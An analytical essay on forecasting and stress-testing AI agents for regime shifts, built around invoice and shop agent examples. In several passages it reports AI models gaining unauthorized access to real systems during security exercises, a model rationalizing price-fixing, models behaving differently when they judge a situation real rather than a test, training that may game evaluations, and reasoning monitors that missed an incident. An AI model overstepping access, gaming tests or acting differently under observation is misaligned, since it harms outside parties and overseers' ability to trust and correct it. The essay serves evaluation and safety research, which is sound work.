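Jones and colleagues took the model as given and tried to forecast its failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, changed the model to make the forecast more accurate. They began by splitting the error of the straight-line method into parts:

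forecast − actual worst score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term comes from fitting a line to a few top scores. For nearly any practical choice of sample sizes, it makes the forecast too high on average, which is the safe direction. The curvature term appears when the true tail is not a straight line.

The occupancy term is the dangerous one because it makes the forecast too low when the test misses a rare group of bad cases that the deployment contains. In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a small grid, and about 0.15% of layouts are full of traps. A test of 100 layouts has an 86% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. So about four times in five, the forecast is based on a test with no trap-filled layouts, but the deployment has at least one.

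Schwarzer and Niekum's *forecastability loss* is a weighted sum of squared forecast errors at several deployment sizes. They fine-tuned models to reduce it, splitting the cases into new test and deployment sets at every step. At first, models often became predictable by getting worse, because raising the actual risk is one way to match a forecast that is too high. The researchers therefore blocked any part of an update that would make a case riskier.

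They tested this on the grid and on a password game, in which a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters has to keep a password secret while a few prompts are optimized to extract it. The table shows the factor by which the squared error of the worst-case forecast fell. "Correction" means adjusting the forecast afterwards without changing the model.

| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
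| Correction only | under 20 | 6 |
| Ordinary training to reduce risk | under 20 | 15 |
| Ordinary training and correction | under 20 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and correction | about 75 | 52 |

These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction makes the typical error about eight times smaller. The models also became safer. In the password game, the chance of a leak on the worst prompt fell about as much as with ordinary training, but the model's behaviour in normal conversations changed far less. On the grid, forecastability training gave better forecasts than ordinary training only after correction.

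The experiments show less about unknown dangers than the title might suggest. The final test used passwords that were new to the model, but the training data included the same rare group of optimized prompts, so the kinds of attack were not new. A harder test would leave one whole kind of attack out of the training data and check whether the forecast still held. A trial with a larger, 8-billion-parameter model gave the same ordering with smaller gains. Schwarzer and Niekum also examined real chatbot conversations and found that the shape of the tail varied greatly with what they measured, so a straight line that fits one kind of failure may not fit another.

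### The limits of one distribution

These forecasts assume that test tasks and real tasks come from the same distribution, and that evaluation awareness does not change the model's behaviour. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between testing and deployment. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model.

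Suppose the company with the invoice agent tests it on 1,000 invoices and measures the chance that each one leads to a misdirected payment. The ten riskiest might have blurred account numbers or come from suppliers with nearly identical names. A line fitted to the risks of those ten could give a good forecast of the risk from the worst invoice in a million, provided the database stays correct, as it was in every test. If someone corrupts the database, ordinary invoices become dangerous, and the company can't use the original ten to estimate how many.

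Wu and Hilton suggest partly getting around this by estimating the chance of a catastrophe over a distribution wide enough to include any input the model might meet in use. The company would then sample some cases with a corrupted database. But the estimate would depend on how often the distribution included such cases, and the company could not work out the right frequency from its records, which contain none.

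## How could an evaluation expose an agent's fragility to a regime shift?

A tester can deliberately change a condition while an agent is working and measure the resulting damage. For the invoice agent, that means corrupting a copy of the supplier database and counting the money that goes to the wrong accounts. As in a bank stress test, the company doesn't need to know how likely the change is. Existing tests of AI agents contain many of the necessary parts, but they mostly lack a comparison that separates the damage caused by the change from the effects of everything else in the run.

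### Two agents, five conditions

Suppose a company is choosing between two agents. It expects normal conditions in 96% of tasks and each of four shifts in 1%.

| Condition | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 93% |
| Prices reverse | 85% | 91% |
| Tool data go stale | 85% | 90% |
| Feedback arrives late | 85% | 88% |
| A counterpart turns dishonest | 85% | 35% |
| Weighted average | 89.8% | 92.3% |

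B leads by 2.5 points on average, although its worst result is 50 points below A's.

If every failure costs the same, B may still be the right choice. It stays ahead until dishonest counterparts appear in about 5.8% of tasks instead of 1%. But failures rarely cost the same. If an ordinary failure costs $100 and a failure with a dishonest counterpart costs c dollars, the average cost per task is

Agent A: 10.05 + 0.0015c

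Agent B: 7.03 + 0.0065c

so A is cheaper once c is above roughly $600. A dishonest supplier could easily take more than that from an agent that trusts it.

Shifts also tend to last. If the 1% represents one bad month in a hundred, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a month would have about 650 failures from B that month, compared with 150 from A.

A tester can find a weakness this large in relatively few runs by pairing each agent with a dishonest counterpart. With 20 such runs per agent, the 50-point gap would be almost four times its standard error. A random sample of 1,000 of the company's tasks would include only about ten with a dishonest counterpart. B would fail six or seven of those, and they would be hard to spot among its 70 or so other failures.

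### Building the test

Each of the test's four steps extends something that engineers or bank supervisors already do. The right-hand column is a proposal, not established practice.

| Step | Established practice | Proposed addition for agents |
|---|---|---|
| List the conditions the agent relies on | Supervisors choose scenarios for banks | Draw the list from the agent's own logs |
| Change one or several | Fault tests for agents, sensitivity tests for banks | Make a lasting change partway through a run |
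| Measure loss as well as success | Business simulations count money | Compare the loss with an identical run that has no change |
| Search backwards from failure | Reverse stress tests for banks, adaptive stress testing for aircraft and cars | Search over the timing of the change and what the agent holds when it comes |

To make the list, a tester can search the agent's logs for every fact it acts on without checking. The invoice agent's logs would contain thousands of database lookups and no calls to suppliers, so "the database is correct" goes on the list. Successful runs are as useful as failed ones, because skipping a check does no damage while the fact remains true. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build and test agents, describes logging whole runs, including prompts, tool calls and outcomes, to look for failures. A tester could use the same logs to look for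 facts the agent relies on. If agents work in teams, their teammates' behaviour belongs on the list too, since cheating can spread from one agent to another.

Here are four possible entries, with changes that a tester could make.

| Condition | Change | What the agent may have built up |
|---|---|---|
| Prices keep rising | They fall by 30% | Stock bought on credit |
| Tool data are current | A price feed freezes but still returns plausible numbers | Orders placed at old prices |
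| The supplier is honest | After 50 good deliveries, it takes a large prepayment and sends nothing | Prepayments, and no other supplier |
| Complaints arrive within a day | They take 60 days | Thousands of repeats of the same mistake |

If a tester can change 20 conditions, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. The tester can try all the single changes and many of the pairs, but has to choose among the rest. Pairs are worth testing because one change can remove the protection against another. For example, a price fall may cost little if the agent sees it immediately, and a frozen price feed costs little while prices are stable. If both happen, the agent keeps buying at prices that are far too high.

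Success rates alone would not reveal most of this fragility, because a $50 payment that arrives a day late and a $500,000 payment that goes to a thief each count as one failure. The tester should also record how much money the agent lost, how many actions it took after the change before detecting it, and how much of the damage the owner could undo.

### Why the change has to come mid-run

An agent's exposure to a regime shift comes from what it has already built up, such as stock, debts, commitments and permissions. Starting a test in the new regime can make the agent look safe because the agent begins with none of these.

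Suppose an agent runs an online shop that starts with $20,000. Wholesale prices keep rising, so buying early always pays off, and the agent buys more and more on credit. By day 100 the shop is worth $24,000, with $100,000 of stock and $76,000 of debt. The agent buys another $10,000 of stock, as usual, just before wholesale prices fall by 30% over the next month. The $110,000 of stock loses $33,000 in value, and the shop now owes $9,000 more than it has.

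If a tester started the same agent with $24,000 in cash and let prices fall from the first day, the agent would lose only $1,000. It would have no stock and no reason to expect prices to rise, so it would buy cautiously.

The gap between those results could come from the shop's finances or from the agent's memory of 100 days in which early buying was profitable. To separate these causes, the tester saves the run on day 100 and continues it from copies. In one copy, a new agent with no memory takes over the shop with its finances unchanged. In another, the experienced agent continues with $24,000 in cash and no stock or debt.

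| Change in net worth over 30 days | Starts with cash only | Starts with the day-100 books |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has no memory of the first 100 days | −$1,000 | −$22,000 |
| Agent remembers them | −$9,000 | −$33,000 |

Of the $32,000 gap, the books alone account for $21,000, the memory for $8,000 and the interaction between them for $3,000. A limit on stock would reduce the part that comes from the books, but an agent that still expects prices to rise could find another way to bet on a rise.

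In general, let V(b, m, r) be the average change in net worth over a fixed period after the change, given the books b, the agent's memory m and the regime r. The two useful quantities on day t are

exposure = V(bₜ, mₜ, old) − V(bₜ, mₜ, new)

built-up loss = V(b₀, m₀, new) − V(bₜ, mₜ, new)

where b₀ is the same net worth held in cash and m₀ is an empty memory. If the shop would have earned $1,000 in the month without the price fall, its exposure on day 100 is $34,000 and its built-up loss is $32,000.

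Repeating the comparison at several dates shows how the exposure grows. On day 25, when the shop was worth $21,000 and held $30,000 of stock, the same price fall would have cost it about $9,000 and left it solvent. Over the next 75 days, its reported net worth rose by $3,000, while its potential loss from the same price fall more than tripled.

Permissions build up in the same way. The company raised the invoice agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $500,000 because the agent had a good record. A test that used a corrupted database but kept the original limit would understate the largest possible misdirected payment by a factor of 100.

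The built-up loss can also be negative. An agent that used the good months to save cash or find another supplier would do better in a mid-run shift than one starting fresh, but a test with only fresh starts would not measure that advantage.

### Searching backwards from a failure

A tester who only tries changes from a list will miss combinations that nobody thought of. Banks use reverse stress tests for this purpose. Engineers have a more automated method called *adaptive stress testing*, which they developed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and later applied to self-driving cars. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors or the movements of a pedestrian. It learns from each trial and looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

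maximize Σ ln P(xₜ) over sequences x₁, x₂, … , x_T that end in failure

where P(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. For the aircraft system, the search found plausible sequences of events that ended in near collisions.

In the shop, the evaluation should search for paths to insolvency. On day 100, a 25% price fall would cause insolvency, and such a fall might have a probability of, say, 1 in 5,000. A 15% fall would also cause it if the supplier demanded immediate repayment and the agent had to sell its stock at low prices. If the smaller fall has a probability of 1 in 50, the demand has a probability of 1 in 20 and the two are independent, their combined probability is 1 in 1,000. The search would return this second path because it is five times as likely as the first. In reality it might be even more likely, since suppliers often want their money back when prices fall.

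This works well when engineers know how often each disturbance occurs. They usually don't know that for a regime shift, so a tester could instead look for the smallest change that causes a given loss. Someone then has to decide whether a 5% price fall is a smaller change than a two-day delivery delay. Designers face the same difficulty when they choose a distance for robust training.

The search can find only failures that the simulator can produce, and some of these may depend on a flaw in the simulator. A person should therefore check that each failure could happen outside it. The search also takes a lot of compute, because every trial is a run of the agent. A search that tries 1,000 changes can reduce this by starting each trial from the same saved midpoint instead of rerunning the first 100 days.

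### Business simulations and fault tests

Business simulations come closest to the proposed test because their agents can build up stock and commitments over a long run. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs one vending machine over roughly 2,000 messages. Some runs went remarkably well, but even the most capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed badly in others. Failures typically began when the agent misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived early, and then went off on a tangent or abandoned the job. A full memory did not explain the failures. These results from early 2025 are weak evidence of how often current models fail, but the cause is still relevant because an agent that acts on one mistaken belief for long enough can incur real losses.

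Later simulations are longer and harsher. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers. In its Arena version, several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. *AutoVend* (2026) covers vending at several sites and examines how performance changes over time and as the business grows. TERMS-Bench tests bargaining under a range of sampled regimes, which seems closer still to testing for a regime shift, but its deals don't affect a wider business, so an agent that accepts a terrible price cannot end up with debts it cannot pay.

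These simulations mainly score an agent by the money it has accumulated. That is better than a success rate, but it combines the results of ordinary trading with those of the agent's response to trouble. An agent that earns $12,000 before a shift and then loses $7,000 ends with the same balance as one that earns $5,000 and loses nothing. The balance also doesn't show how the agent made its money. In one business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 rationalized taking part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

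Noise also makes the effect of a shift hard to measure. In the Vending-Bench simulations, a language model writes the suppliers' replies, so two runs can diverge even if the agent makes the same decisions. Suppose chance alone gives the shop's monthly result a standard deviation of $5,000. To measure the effect to within a standard error of $500, a tester would need 200 runs with the shift and 200 without it. *E-Commerce Bench*, which simulates up to four online stores with a shared warehouse, makes its supplier economics reproducible. That would remove some of the noise, so a comparison that pairs runs with and without the shift should need fewer runs.

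Fault tests can miss fragility to a regime shift for different reasons. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random with the same probability throughout a run, so the agent faced a rougher regime but never a change of regime. They also limited their study to natural variation and accidental faults, which excludes a counterpart who turns dishonest. They borrowed from aviation and car safety the principle that systems should degrade gracefully rather than fail abruptly. B meets that standard in three of the four shifts, so it would pass only if the tester left out the other one.

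### Models told they were in a simulation

Real incidents can reveal conditions that no test had varied. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them internet access anyway, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a longer assessment in September.

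The first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it has access to real systems and no permitted way to finish its task. Anthropic later built a simulation of those conditions. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in the simulation about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the result for the newer models because they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

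The September assessment also used a method very close to the mid-run comparison. Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the original runs, edited the evidence they saw, and recorded whether their actions changed.

- Claude Mythos 5 went on with the attack when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the edits suggested that nobody had authorized the attack.
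- An internal research model had stopped when it realized that its target was real. In most of the restarts, it carried on.

The research model's result is a good reason to restart a run many times from the same midpoint. In July, Anthropic was reassured because its most recent model had stopped by itself, but the restarts suggest that this was partly luck. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

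In another experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the run without the earlier steps. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognize signs of a real system. This resembles the difference between the shop agents with and without memory of rising prices. The original seems to have interpreted each new piece of evidence in light of what it had already concluded.

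The comparison with a regime shift is imperfect because the internet connection was open from the start of each run. The evidence available to the model changed, and a mistaken interpretation built up instead of stock or debt. Still, the incidents support testing several conditions at once. Anthropic says its earlier tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and also had no permitted solution.

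### When safety depends on limited capability

The argument that a model is safe to deploy can also depend on a condition that may change. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's report.

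If a model can't carry out a harmful plan without getting caught, a company can tolerate some doubt about whether it would try. But the next model may be able to, even if the company keeps every safeguard in place. The *Risk Report* lists the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

METR's reviews of a different risk, that models automate research and development, suggest how quickly such a reason can weaken. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating this work was very low. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and relied instead on later evidence that the model could not do research and development in key fields. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk low, this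 time for the models of mid-July, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

A regime-shift test should include changes to the agent's own limitations. Suppose an invoice agent can't open new bank accounts, and its owner relies on that to prevent fraud. The owner can give a test copy that ability in a simulation and measure what happens. A capability that comes from a better model is harder to simulate in advance, so the owner also has to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

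### Objections to the test

There is no limit to the number of possible shifts, but many of them would do the same damage. A trade dispute, a new competitor or a change in fashion could each cut the value of a shop's stock by 30%, and a tester can measure the loss without predicting which of them will happen.

That doesn't help with a dependency missing from the list. Testers could estimate how many they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If two people independently list 20 conditions each and 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

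20 × 20 / 16 = 25

If two reviewers each list 20 regime shifts that could make an agent fail, and 16 appear on both lists, multiplying the list lengths and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 25. The reviewers have found 24 between them, so about one is missing. If only eight appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50, of which they have found 32. The estimate is probably too low, because two people with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so their lists are unlikely to be fully independent.

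Making the test realistic is harder. A sudden price crash just after a long calm period might itself suggest a test, and an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude first had to say whether its situation was a test or real use, and it misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worried that this kind of awareness might weaken the results of alignment tests.

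How much it matters that an agent recognizes a test depends on what the tester wants to learn. An agent that loses $33,000 of simulated money when prices fall has probably shown a real lack of skill, even if it knew the money was fake, since it had no obvious reason to lose on purpose. A good result is weaker evidence when the question is whether the agent would break a rule, because the agent may have behaved well only because it recognized the test. The 2026 incidents point to another danger, that models used to tests may mistake a real situation for one and take risks they would otherwise avoid.

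Developers can also train models to score well on an evaluation. AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. If developers trained B against the dishonest counterpart in the test, its score might rise from 35% to 85%. B might have learned to deal with dishonesty in general, or only to recognize suppliers that cheat after exactly 50 good deliveries.

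Held-back scenarios can help show whether an agent's improvement is general or specific to the test. The tester might keep one kind of dishonesty out of training, such as a supplier that slowly lowers its quality, and vary the date on which each change occurs. If the agent scores 85% on the familiar kind and 40% on the new one, most of the improvement was specific to the test. Anthropic has added a version of the misconfigured exercise to its own testing before each release. That will help it catch a repeat of the same failure, but good results will be weaker evidence if developers also adjust their models until they pass.

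### Limits, reserves and fallbacks

The loss measured in a test can be turned directly into a limit. If the shop's owner can afford to lose $12,000 in a 30% price fall, the agent should hold at most

$12,000 / 0.30 = $40,000

of stock. The limit has to cover the total, because a cap of $5,000 on each order would still let the agent accumulate $100,000 of stock in 20 orders. The owner can raise the limit after a better test result, but a longer run of profits while prices rise is not a reason to raise it.

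For the invoice agent, the owner could set aside a reserve based on how long a fault goes unnoticed:

reserve = payments per day × days until someone notices × share misdirected × share never recovered

If payments total $500,000 a day, the delay is three days, 20% of the money is misdirected and half of that is never recovered, the reserve is $150,000. A daily check that cut the delay to one day would reduce the reserve to $50,000, so the owner can compare the cost of the check with the $100,000 it frees up.

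These figures are losses if the shift happens. Safety engineers often also want to know how likely it is. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A regime-shift test can't show that an agent meets such a target, because the tester chose the shift and doesn't know how often it will occur.

Owners also need to plan for what happens after a shift begins. Xu suggests letting agents take low-risk actions, such as looking up data, with little checking, and requiring more evidence or a person's approval for irreversible ones, such as payments. When conditions look unusual, owners could require approval for more kinds of action.

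Switching an agent off can be risky because its stock and debts remain. The owner can also test this from the saved midpoint. In the shop, leaving the agent in charge during the price fall costs $33,000. Freezing all its activity costs $30,000, because the unsold stock loses 30% of its value. Handing its stock and debts to an agent with no memory of rising prices costs $22,000.

A fallback might also let the company keep B's higher average. If it used B normally and switched to A whenever a counterpart turned dishonest, the weighted success rate would be 92.8%, better than either agent alone. A simple rule could trigger the switch after three failures in a row. With B's success rate at 35%, the trigger would take about eight tasks on average, and under normal conditions it would cause a false alarm about once every 3,100 tasks. But if the company learns only after 60 days that a task has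 failed, B could handle thousands more before the switch. A test that combines a dishonest counterpart with delayed feedback would reveal this weakness.

The signal that triggers the fallback should not rely on the agent's mistaken belief. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.
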